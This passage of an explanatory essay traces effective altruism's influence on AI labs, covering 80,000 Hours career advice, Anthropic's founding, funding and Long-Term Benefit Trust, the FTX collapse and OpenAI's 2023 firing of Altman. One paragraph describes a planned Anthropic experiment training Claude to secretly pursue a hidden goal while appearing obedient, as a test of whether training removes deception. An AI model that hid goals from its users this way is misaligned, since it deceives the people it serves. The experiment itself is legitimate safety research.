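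*Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, by 80,000 Hours, estimated in 2022 that about 300 people worldwide were working directly on the problem. That gives a rough upper limit on the movement's share of a lab's staff. OpenAI had around 770 employees in November 2023, so if a third of the 300 had worked there, they would have made up 13% of its staff. A third is a generous guess, because the 300 also included people at other labs, universities and nonprofits, and not all of them were effective altruists. So even at a lab that recruited heavily from the movement, the great majority of employees did other work and probably had other reasons for being there.

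The programmes also produced few of the people in charge. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were in the field before most of the fellowships existed. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post on the movement's forum, argues that effective altruists and rationalists admired careful research much more than building companies and managing people, and that 80,000 Hours mostly featured researchers. This route into the labs was therefore good at supplying people who could find a problem with a model, but they usually had to persuade someone else to delay its release.

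### What sociologists found

Ahmed began her study in 2022. As a graduate student at Berkeley, she had noticed a close-knit group at AI events that was outside the mainstream but well placed to have influence, and Bankman-Fried's money seemed likely to increase that influence. She and her colleagues, at UCLA and Princeton, examined four of the community's activities: career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

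They concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and people worried about extinction had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Its activities reinforce one another. Recruits come in through career advice, learn on forums which questions matter, and read forecasts that make those questions urgent. They can then win prizes for working on them. Members take the community's ideas with them into jobs in companies, universities and government.

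Ahmed also kept meeting people in effective altruism merchandise who told her they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community. On the forums, she and her colleagues saw people suggest leaving out or playing down a project's link to the movement. Both habits make it hard to say who at a lab is an effective altruist, and the second will make any count based on public statements too low.

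Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023), published during the fight over OpenAI, cited the study's finding that many of the community's policy proposals amounted to leaving companies to regulate themselves. The article added that talk of safety had given OpenAI good publicity while the company moved fast.

The study explains how the community recruits and keeps people, but it does not count them and cannot show that hiring them changed how a lab acted. It also leaves out other groups worried about AI, such as researchers who study bias and discrimination. Ahmed is a critic of the movement, and told Hendrix that the urgency around AI safety was "manufactured". Readers who think the danger is real may see the same forums and fellowships as the ordinary way to build a new field.

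Later research has looked more at what safety researchers do. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examines 2,182 papers on AI safety and 4,226 on AI ethics from 2020 to 2025. Of the safety papers, 97.1% appeared at conferences on machine learning or language processing, about 1% studied people, and hardly any dealt with the catastrophic risks that the field gives as its reason for existing. The sample probably understates work on those risks, because much of it appears in forum posts and company reports. Still, the finding fits the complaint that recruits who came to prevent extinction end up testing and improving current models. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), based on a survey and interviews, adds that technical researchers are more likely to undervalue research on people and that they work less often with other disciplines.

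The movement is also only one reason that labs are full of people who expect AI to transform the world. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers at frontier labs say that "deep believers" often leave universities to join them. More sceptical interviewees point out that labs answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. Money also draws people. The journalist Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that many people in AI believe anyone without shares in a leading lab will have no economic power.

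### Whether a safety-minded person should take the job

The first argument for working at a lab is that labs have the strongest models, the most computing power and many of the best colleagues, and that a safety team can put what it learns straight into the product. Some of the work, such as stopping thieves from copying a powerful model, is useful even at a reckless company. A careful lab can also set an example for others. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) points out that after Anthropic published a policy in 2023 on scaling up its models responsibly, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote similar ones within about a year.

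Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after leaving Open Philanthropy, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he thinks humanity is handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as it could. But he doesn't believe that every lab wants to slow down but feels forced to race, and he says Anthropic is managing to compete while putting safety first. He has a personal stake in that conclusion because he works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

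Critics reply that safety work often helps a company sell its product, as training on human ratings did at OpenAI. Safety staff can also make a company look more trustworthy than it is. The academic who followed the links from the YouTube film had once written a report with OpenAI researchers on how outsiders could check a lab's claims, and working with them made the academic trust OpenAI more. Those researchers didn't know that the company's leaders were meanwhile writing contracts that could strip departing staff of their equity if they criticised the company. The academic says some people who joined OpenAI for safety reasons now feel they were "useful idiots".

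The same critic thinks universities suffered too, because idealistic researchers who might have accepted low academic salaries could instead join companies with the movement's approval, and funders lost interest in academic work. That left fewer independent experts to advise governments or contradict the labs. Others worry that high pay and like-minded colleagues can change employees' views without any good argument, and that confidentiality agreements may stop researchers from taking important safety findings elsewhere.

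80,000 Hours rejects the common argument that taking a harmful job is acceptable because someone else would do it anyway. A company presumably offers the job to the person it expects to do it best, so that person will probably speed up the work more than the runner-up would. A talented safety researcher makes a difference for the same reason. The effect of taking a job therefore depends a great deal on the particular role and on whether the company's leaders will act on bad news.

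People who think no lab can be trusted, or that nobody will ever be able to control a superintelligent machine, consider all this irrelevant. One commenter on 80,000 Hours' 2023 version of the advice compared working at a lab to working for an oil company, or to joining the Manhattan Project after hearing that the first bomb had a 10% chance of igniting the atmosphere. Someone defending the advice replied that it was less clear whether AI progress was harmful overall, and that having a careful lab in the lead might greatly reduce the risk.

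### How the advice changed

80,000 Hours published that advice in June 2023 and rewrote it in August 2024. Introducing the new version, Koehler (2024) explained that the organisation had since become more concerned about work at these companies because of events including the fight over Altman's firing and the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team. The overall verdict in both versions is "it's complicated", but the second is more cautious in its details.

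| Question | June 2023 | August 2024, with later edits |
|---|---|---|
| Can you change the company from inside? | Shaping its approach to safety is listed among the advantages | A possible bonus, but probably not a main reason to join |
| Are the leading labs trustworthy? | OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic "seem reasonably inclined towards safety" | Specific warnings about OpenAI |
| What about work that makes AI more capable? | Probably harmful overall, though many junior jobs are not | Avoid it if speeding up AI is a main effect, with some exceptions |
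| Which other jobs are doubtful? | Marketing, fundraising and commercial work | Most jobs, including sales, design and operations, unless you trust the leadership |
| What might go wrong for you? | Stress, and a gradual change in your views | The same, plus pay that makes it hard to think clearly or leave |

Karnofsky co-founded the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. A note to the advice discloses that he is married to Daniela Amodei, who has equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The rewritten advice strongly criticizes OpenAI and cites a ranking that puts Anthropic first for avoiding extreme risks. There is no sign that the funder asked for either, and the criticisms of OpenAI rest on public events, but an adviser with no such ties would be easier to trust on the choice between the two companies.

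The job board was slower to change. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* criticises the board for listing lab jobs that looked like lobbying or engineering support, and for giving no warning about the companies' past behaviour. In July 2024, the forum user Raemon argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that OpenAI had lost any claim to free help with hiring. Raemon accepted that a few skilled people might still do good there, but thought a public job board was the wrong way to find them.

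Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, answered that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer. He too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to preventing extinction, and the board now listed only OpenAI jobs in information security and direct safety work. Raemon asked how he could tell whether a job that OpenAI labelled "alignment" really was. Barnes said he relied largely on the company's descriptions of its teams, which he did not expect to be outright lies. Another commenter doubted that anyone who first heard of an OpenAI job from 80,000 Hours would achieve much there. A defender of the listings replied that OpenAI would fill the posts anyway, and that it was better if the people it hired cared about safety. 80,000 Hours kept the listings and reworded its disclaimers.

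In 2025 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to AGI, which it thought the labs might plausibly build by 2030. By 2026 it was also addressing people who already worked at the labs. Its *What should you do next?* page tells them they have rare influence that may soon disappear, and gives three examples from OpenAI of how to use it. One is a group of current employees whose objections to the company's political activities won some commitments. The other two are former employees, Kokotajlo and Leung, who is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute.

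## 2021 to October 2023: Anthropic, FTX and the movement's standing before the firing

Several senior staff left OpenAI around the end of 2020, and in 2021 seven of them founded a competitor, Anthropic. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists them as Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Anthropic has had closer ties to effective altruism than any other frontier lab. Funders linked to the movement supplied most of Anthropic's early money, and people from the movement's charities served on the trust that was supposed to hold the company to its mission.

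### Why they left OpenAI

In a 2022 podcast, the Amodeis recalled a small group meeting in backyards, in masks, during the pandemic. They wanted to make a "focused research bet" with people who already agreed with one another. Dario Amodei explained the bet in a 2023 interview. He and his colleagues had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and had come to believe that models would keep getting better with more computing power. They also believed that computing power alone would not give a model good values, so safety work was needed too. The founders told Vox in 2023 that they had wanted to build a company that put safety first from the start.

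Metz and colleagues trace the split to OpenAI's deal with Microsoft and Amodei's failed attempt to have Altman removed. Amodei has denied that the deal was the reason. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to pursue your own with people you trust. Both accounts can be true, since failing to change a company's leadership is a good reason to start another. Effective altruism is not the motive in either account, despite the Amodeis' earlier ties to it.

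The founders' plan required them to build the kind of system they feared. Kaplan told Vox that safety research was held back by a lack of experiments on the strongest models, which only well-funded companies can build. In one such experiment, the researcher Evan Hubinger planned to train a version of Anthropic's model, Claude, to secretly try to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible while appearing to obey its user. If standard training failed to remove the deception, that would be a warning about later models.

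In 2022 Amodei said that Anthropic should stay close to the state of the art without racing ahead of other labs or adding to the hype. By 2023 Anthropic was seeking up to $5 billion from investors, according to a leaked pitch, for models that "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". Raising that much made Anthropic dependent on the investors who could provide it, and Vox remarked that the case for raising billions to do safety research could seem self-serving.

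### The first investors

Anthropic announced its first funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind a decade earlier, led it. Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also invested. The investors in this round got a seat on the board, and by 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's lead grantmaker on AI governance, held it. Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that Anthropic cared more about safety than other labs did, but that he wasn't sure anyone should be handling such dangerous technology.

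The second round, in April 2022, raised $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried led it, and about $500 million came from his companies. That was 71% of what Anthropic raised in its first two rounds. Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, two of his senior colleagues who later pleaded guilty to fraud, also invested.

FTX's shares in Anthropic carried no votes. Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that Bankman-Fried had seemed a natural investor because he was optimistic about AI and cared about its safety. But Amodei said he had noticed enough warning signs to keep him off the board and give him non-voting stock. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying so after the fraud came to light, but Bankman-Fried did not in fact get a board seat, even though FTX invested nearly 17 times the $30 million for which Open Philanthropy had got one at OpenAI.

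When FTX went bankrupt, its stake in Anthropic became one of its most valuable assets. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the stake at roughly 8% and reports that the bankruptcy estate sold it to institutional investors in 2024 for $884 million, though that sum covered only about two-thirds of the shares. The estate sold the rest a few months later for about $452 million, for a total of about $1.34 billion, or 2.7 times what FTX had paid. Had the estate kept the stake, it would have been worth about $44 billion at the price of Anthropic's stock listing in November 2026, assuming later share issues had cut it to 4%.

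Money from the movement mattered most to Anthropic in these first two years. Google had invested some $400 million by the summer of 2023, and by May 2024 Amazon and Google had together invested about $6 billion. Without Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, Anthropic might still have found investors, but it would have had to ask people who cared less about its mission. The founders had designed the company's governance partly with such investors in mind.

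### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and can dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic argues that this works badly when a product can greatly harm people who never deal with the company, much as a factory's pollution harms its neighbours. Anthropic is therefore a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh the public good against profit, though the public cannot sue them for weighing it badly. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, calls this legal form "a flexibility, not a mandate" in TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* (2024).

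The trust gives directors a reason to use that flexibility. It holds Class T stock, which lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. The stock pays no dividends, and the trustees cannot sell it. Under the 2023 design, the trust would choose one of five directors at first, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. It said it was starting gradually partly so that it could correct mistakes in an untested structure.

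The trust is meant to have five trustees, with modest pay, no shares in the company and one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. They must consult the company first, but Israel told Vox that its executives have no veto. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped draft the rules as the company's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees get advance notice of certain major decisions and can ask for information. The company may refuse a request, for example to protect customers' secrets or when answering would take far more effort than it is worth.

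The arrangement could be changed in three ways:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could act alone, without the trustees' consent. The share of votes required would grow over time.

The trust took up its powers slowly. It was due to elect its first director in the autumn of 2023 but did so only in May 2024, when it chose Jay Kreps, the head of a data company. Muehlhauser, the director from Open Philanthropy, left the board at the same time. TIME reported that the trust would be entitled to a second seat that July and a third that November, but Anthropic did not announce that trust-appointed directors made up a majority until April 2026, when it added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the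 drug company Novartis.

Even then, the trust's majority was open to dispute. Ewan Kingston, a professor who teaches business ethics, thinks it probably included Daniela Amodei, the company's president, whose seat had been due to pass to the trust. Kreps resigned a month later, which left the trust's directors with half of the six remaining seats.

### How it differs from OpenAI's board

OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2023 had more direct power than Anthropic's trust. Board members controlled the company, had no duty to increase profits for investors and chose their own successors. A majority of them could dismiss the chief executive in a single meeting. Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss its chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They can only replace directors, who would then decide whether to dismiss him. Anthropic's directors also answer to its stockholders,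 who elect some of them.

In the days after Altman's firing, worried investors and customers kept asking Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them that it couldn't. Amodei told TIME that the company's "checks and balances" made such a crisis much less likely. His claim is plausible, but this protection is also the design's main weakness, because a structure that stops trustees from removing a chief executive suddenly and for poor reasons will also slow them down if they have good ones. OpenAI's board had all the formal power it needed and still lost, because employees and investors could threaten to take their work and money elsewhere, as they could at Anthropic.

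### Who the trustees have been

The first five trustees came largely from effective altruism. Vox wrote in 2023 that they seemed to "draw disproportionately from one particular social movement". The table gives each trustee's main job when appointed.

| Trustee | Served | Job | Personal ties to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | 2023 to now | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Former managing director of GiveWell |
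| Kanika Bahl | 2023 to 2026 at the latest | Head of the charity Evidence Action | Her charity has long received money on GiveWell's advice |
| Zach Robinson | 2023 to 2026 at the latest | Interim head of Effective Ventures US | Later led the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 to 2024 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Former technical adviser to Open Philanthropy |
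| Jason Matheny | 2023 | Head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute | Former researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford |
| Richard Fontaine | 2025 to now | Head of the Center for a New American Security | None known |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | 2026 | Former California Supreme Court judge | None known |
| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 to now | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | None known |
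| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 to now | Harvard astrophysicist | None known |

All five original trustees had a tie to the movement, and only Shah remains. The newer trustees are better known outside the movement, and Anthropic has praised their experience in national security, law and economics. They may be better able to deal with governments, but none of them specializes in making AI systems do what people intend. Kingston quotes an earlier critic, Zach Stein-Perlman, who found it concerning that the trust had lost its two AI safety experts without replacing them.

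Worry about AI did not necessarily end when ties to the movement did. Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, a bleak view that few people in effective altruism share.

Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. His seat was still empty in late October. Nothing suggests that he did the company any favours as a trustee, but his move raises a question about trustees' independence. A rule against owning shares does less to keep them disinterested if they can hope for a job at the company afterwards.

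### The trust after the stock listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust now elects four of the seven directors through a single Class T share. The seven founders jointly hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors, so ordinary shareholders cannot outvote them on those matters. The founders decide by majority how to cast that vote, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

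La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that the trust elects three directors on its own and nominates a fourth, whom it cannot appoint or remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are expected to control that committee. Suppose the trustees wanted to replace Dario Amodei as chief executive over the founders' objections, and a simple majority of the board was enough. The trustees could fill three seats with people who agreed with them, but they would need a fourth vote from a director whom the founders' committee had approved.

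Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors on the nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes the company a "controlled company", and that it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The exemption has therefore allowed one of the founders to help decide whom the trust may appoint.

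This will change if enough founders leave. Their special share will then lapse, and the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. The trust would have the most influence on the board at that point, but that could be many years away, and Anthropic's leaders expect AI to become extremely powerful long before then.

### Whether the trust is too weak

Critics within effective altruism began to doubt the trust soon after Anthropic announced it. The company had not published the trust agreement or said how large a supermajority of stockholders could override the trustees. If the largest investors could abolish the trust at will, the trustees might never risk a decision those investors opposed.

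The filing for the stock listing resolved some of these questions, but the argument continues. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have their own class of stock for voting on special matters, which they hold almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación that trustees who disagreed with the company would have to go to the trouble of removing directors, and might not be able to remove a majority. Some investors complain instead that the trust and the founders together leave ordinary shareholders with too little say.

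Anthropic has defended the override as a deliberate "failsafe". It argues that the trust is an experiment, that such experiments rarely work the first time, and that the design must therefore be correctable as well as hard to undo. It also says the trustees are there to make sure that leaders take rare, extreme risks seriously, for instance by testing a model for catastrophic dangers before releasing it, and not to interfere in everyday business. In its prospectus, the company calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

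That last argument may be right about these founders, but it depends on the public trusting them personally, which the trustees were supposed to make less necessary. The trustees are also not known to have forced Anthropic to do anything it did not want to do. This could mean that the company has behaved well, that the trustees have persuaded it in private, or that they have little power.

### The collapse of FTX

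FTX did far more harm to effective altruism than to Anthropic. Bankman-Fried had been the movement's best-known success. When he was a student, MacAskill had encouraged him to take a well-paid job and give the money away, and by 2022 Bankman-Fried was one of the world's richest people under 30. His Future Fund, which MacAskill advised, launched that February and had committed about $160 million by September, much of it to work on AI and other existential risks.

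In early November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX and found that about $8 billion was missing. The company had lent it to Bankman-Fried's trading firm, which had spent it on loans, investments, political donations and property. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts on 2 November 2023, two weeks before OpenAI's board fired Altman.

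People disagreed about whether the movement's ideas were to blame. Bankman-Fried took expected value further than most effective altruists would. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to play repeatedly. After ten rounds the expected number of Earths would be 22% higher, but the chance that any were left would be about one in 840. Someone who reasons like this about money may well gamble with other people's deposits. MacAskill wrote in the week of the collapse that effective altruists had long warned against thinking that good ends justify any means, and that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he had betrayed the movement too. A few days later Bankman-Fried told a Vox reporter that much of his talk about ethics had been a front.

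Fortune (2023) described FTX's high-minded language as "flimflam to justify robbing people". That description blames Sam Bankman-Fried more than the movement, but the movement's leaders had helped make him famous. TIME reported in March 2023 that several of them had heard warnings about his conduct years earlier. Effective Ventures, the movement's umbrella charity, later agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

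In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996, and in February TIME published accounts by women who said that men in the movement had sexually harassed them. Semafor called FTX's fall the movement's first major crisis and the fight at OpenAI its second. Any later loss of reputation therefore started from an already low level, at least among people who followed technology or philanthropy. Most of the public had no opinion of the movement. An April 2022 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities suggested that fewer than one American adult in ten had heard of effective altruism.

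### Fear of AI becomes respectable

Concern about the dangers of AI, effective altruism's main worry, spread even as the movement itself lost support. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, and gave millions of people their first experience of a capable language model. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it, but the heads of the three leading labs did not. In May Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers.

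On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it, as did Hinton, Bengio and more than 300 others. Fifteen years earlier, few people outside Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's circles held this view.

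The statement did not mention effective altruism, although the movement had funded much of the work of the group behind it, the Center for AI Safety. Open Philanthropy had given the center about $5.2 million in 2022, and FTX had given it $6.5 million. But money cannot explain why Hinton or Bengio signed, since they had established careers and said that recent progress had changed their minds. The lab chiefs' signatures are weaker evidence of belief, because the statement committed them to nothing and some critics suspected that talk of extinction made their products sound more powerful or would encourage rules that smaller competitors could not afford. However, Legg had said much the same in 2011, long before he had a product to sell.

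Governments took up the subject within months. On 1 November Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In the year between the FTX scandal and Altman's firing, scientists, company heads and ministers had therefore come to support the worry about AI.

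### The movement's critics before November 2023

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team, was one of the first prominent critics of effective altruism's role in AI. She lost that job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. In a November 2022 essay for WIRED, she argued that the movement's billionaires had steered money and talented students towards a speculative threat from superintelligence. In her account, the labs they funded then raced to build the systems they feared. She added that these systems repeated prejudices from their training data and relied on badly paid workers to label it, while a few companies gained more power.

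Gebru's account of the race fits Anthropic well, since its founders said openly that they had to build frontier models to study them, but it fits the industry as a whole less well. She counted Musk and Thiel among the billionaires behind this work, but neither was really an effective altruist, and far more of the money came from companies such as Microsoft and Google. People can also worry about both biased software and extinction, though the two camps did compete for attention. When the pause letter came out in March 2023, Gebru and three colleagues objected that it was about imagined future minds and left out people whom AI was already harming.

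Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who shared the concern about extinction, argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the study of existential risk relied too heavily on the views of a small, unrepresentative group with utopian hopes for technology. They wanted more diverse researchers and more democratic ways of deciding which risks to run. They said that some colleagues had urged them not to publish, for fear of losing funding from effective altruists. Their complaint about concentrated money looked stronger after FTX failed.

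In October 2023 Politico reported that an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies. Critics quoted in the article feared that the advisers would steer lawmakers towards distant dangers and towards rules that suited the leading labs. Developers who wanted faster progress also criticised effective altruism. They had begun calling themselves effective accelerationists in 2022 to mock the movement, and were still a small online group.

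Altman was also already critical of effective altruism. The Wall Street Journal reported in the week after his firing that he had called it an "incredibly flawed movement" with "very weird emergent behavior". It is unclear exactly when he first said this. He had signed the statement on extinction risk from AI in May 2023 and spent much of that spring telling governments that AI could do serious harm, so his criticism of the movement is not evidence that he thought AI was safe.

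## November 2023: why OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, and what part effective altruism played

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, and he was chief executive again by the following Wednesday. Two of the four directors who voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had close ties to effective altruism, so many people assumed the movement was behind the firing. The directors explained very little at the time. Most of the evidence about their reasons came out later, much of it under oath in Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission.

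### From the vote to Altman's return

The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (president and board chair) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist). The other three were Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo of Quora. The bylaws let a majority remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

Around noon California time on November 17, Altman learned on a video call that he was being fired. Sutskever told Brockman about the firing on another call within half an hour. The board then announced, without giving examples, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that it no longer had confidence in him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman from the board but wanted him to stay as president. He resigned that day, as did three senior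 researchers. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, had almost no notice of the firing.

On Saturday the 18th, investors including Microsoft and Thrive Capital pressed for Altman to be reinstated. Altman planned his return from his house in San Francisco with lawyers, former staff, the communications consultant Chris Lehane and Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb. The directors agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, but missed the deadline to do so. They also spoke to Anthropic about a merger that weekend.

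On Sunday the 19th, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati wanted to rehire both men, but the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, who used to run the video site Twitch. He was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. According to press reports, two other technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, turned down the job.

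Microsoft then hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team. On Monday the 20th, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors stepped down. Sutskever signed it too, and publicly apologised for his part in the firing.

The letter shows how little support the board had, but it is poor evidence about whether the directors had good reasons, because they had not told the staff what those reasons were. Many employees also stood to lose money, because the firing had put at risk a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at $86 billion.

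Late on Tuesday the 21st, the two sides agreed on terms. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat and accepted an investigation into his conduct. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo, who had voted with them to fire Altman, stayed. Bret Taylor, a former head of Salesforce, joined the board as chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined as a director. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, later testified that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

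### The proposal to merge with Anthropic

In his deposition for Musk's lawsuit on 1 October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), Sutskever recalled a board call on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing. Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. According to press reports at the time, the board approached Dario Amodei, who refused to negotiate.

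This is the most suggestive episode of the week for anyone who suspects a plot by effective altruists. Toner used to work for Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Karnofsky was Daniela Amodei's husband. At the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked Sutskever about each of these connections. OpenAI had an interest in raising them, because the firing reflects less badly on Altman if a competitor's friends were behind it.

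But a group that had planned to hand OpenAI to Anthropic would probably have approached Anthropic before firing Altman, and practical obstacles would not have stopped it so soon. The directors also tried to recruit Friedman and Wang, neither of whom was known as an effective altruist. And they had a reason besides personal ties to consider a merger. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The talks suggest that Toner trusted Anthropic's leaders with the technology, but they are much weaker evidence of why she had voted to fire Altman.

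### Four votes out of six

People have disagreed about how many effective altruists were on the board. In September 2023, OpenAI told a journalist that "none of our board members are effective altruists", Semafor reported during the crisis. Semafor counted three directors with deep ties to the movement: Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* named only Toner and McCauley. The table lists the ties behind these counts.

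| Director | Position in November 2023 | Ties to effective altruism | Part in the firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at a Georgetown University think tank | Worked at Open Philanthropy, which funded the think tank; on the board of GovAI | Voted for it |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur and RAND scientist | On the boards of Effective Ventures and GovAI; MacAskill had called her one of the movement's "senior figures" | Voted for it |
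| Adam D'Angelo | Head of Quora | Worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook; on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana | Voted for it |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | None known, though he shared the worry about AI | Voted for it |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's president | None known | Learned of it afterwards |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | None known; a critic of the movement | Dismissed |

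The most defensible count of directors who belonged to the effective altruism movement is two. OpenAI's denial may have meant that no director used the label, but Toner and McCauley had both helped to run organisations at the centre of the movement. D'Angelo's ties are to one of its donors, and are ordinary for people who have worked together in Silicon Valley.

The board had six members, so removing Altman took four votes. Altman and Brockman would have voted against it, so all four other directors had to vote for it. Effective altruists could not have removed Altman without Sutskever, whether there were two of them on the board (Toner and McCauley) or three (with D'Angelo). But Toner's and McCauley's votes were just as necessary as his, and either of them could have blocked the removal by voting no.

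The vote was possible only because the board had shrunk. At the start of 2023 it had nine members, and removing Altman would have taken five votes. Reid Hoffman (a co-founder of LinkedIn), Shivon Zilis (a venture capitalist) and Will Hurd (a former congressman) then left for unrelated reasons. Once two of them had gone, four of the seven remaining votes were enough. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". If OpenAI had filled the empty seats promptly, the four would probably have needed to persuade a fifth director.

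The journalist Garrison Lovely replied to Semafor's article the day after it appeared, in *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* He accepted that Toner and McCauley had deep ties to the movement, and harshly criticized OpenAI's claim that they had none. But he found no mention of D'Angelo on the movement's main forum, where Toner's name came up 87 times and McCauley's 24 times, and none of the longtime effective altruists he asked thought D'Angelo was one of them. He also objected to calling Sutskever sympathetic to the movement because he worried about AI, since the same reasoning would make Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking sympathetic too.

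Semafor also charged that effective altruists were cut off from practical expertise. It cited an early report that the board had not thought it needed lawyers or communications professionals before it acted. Lovely agreed that the directors had botched the firing, but pointed out that two of the four who voted for it were senior executives of multibillion-dollar companies they had co-founded. He doubted that the two effective altruists could have passed their inexperience on to the other two. Sutskever's testimony gave some support to both sides. He said the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced in "board matters", and he did not exempt himself or D'Angelo.

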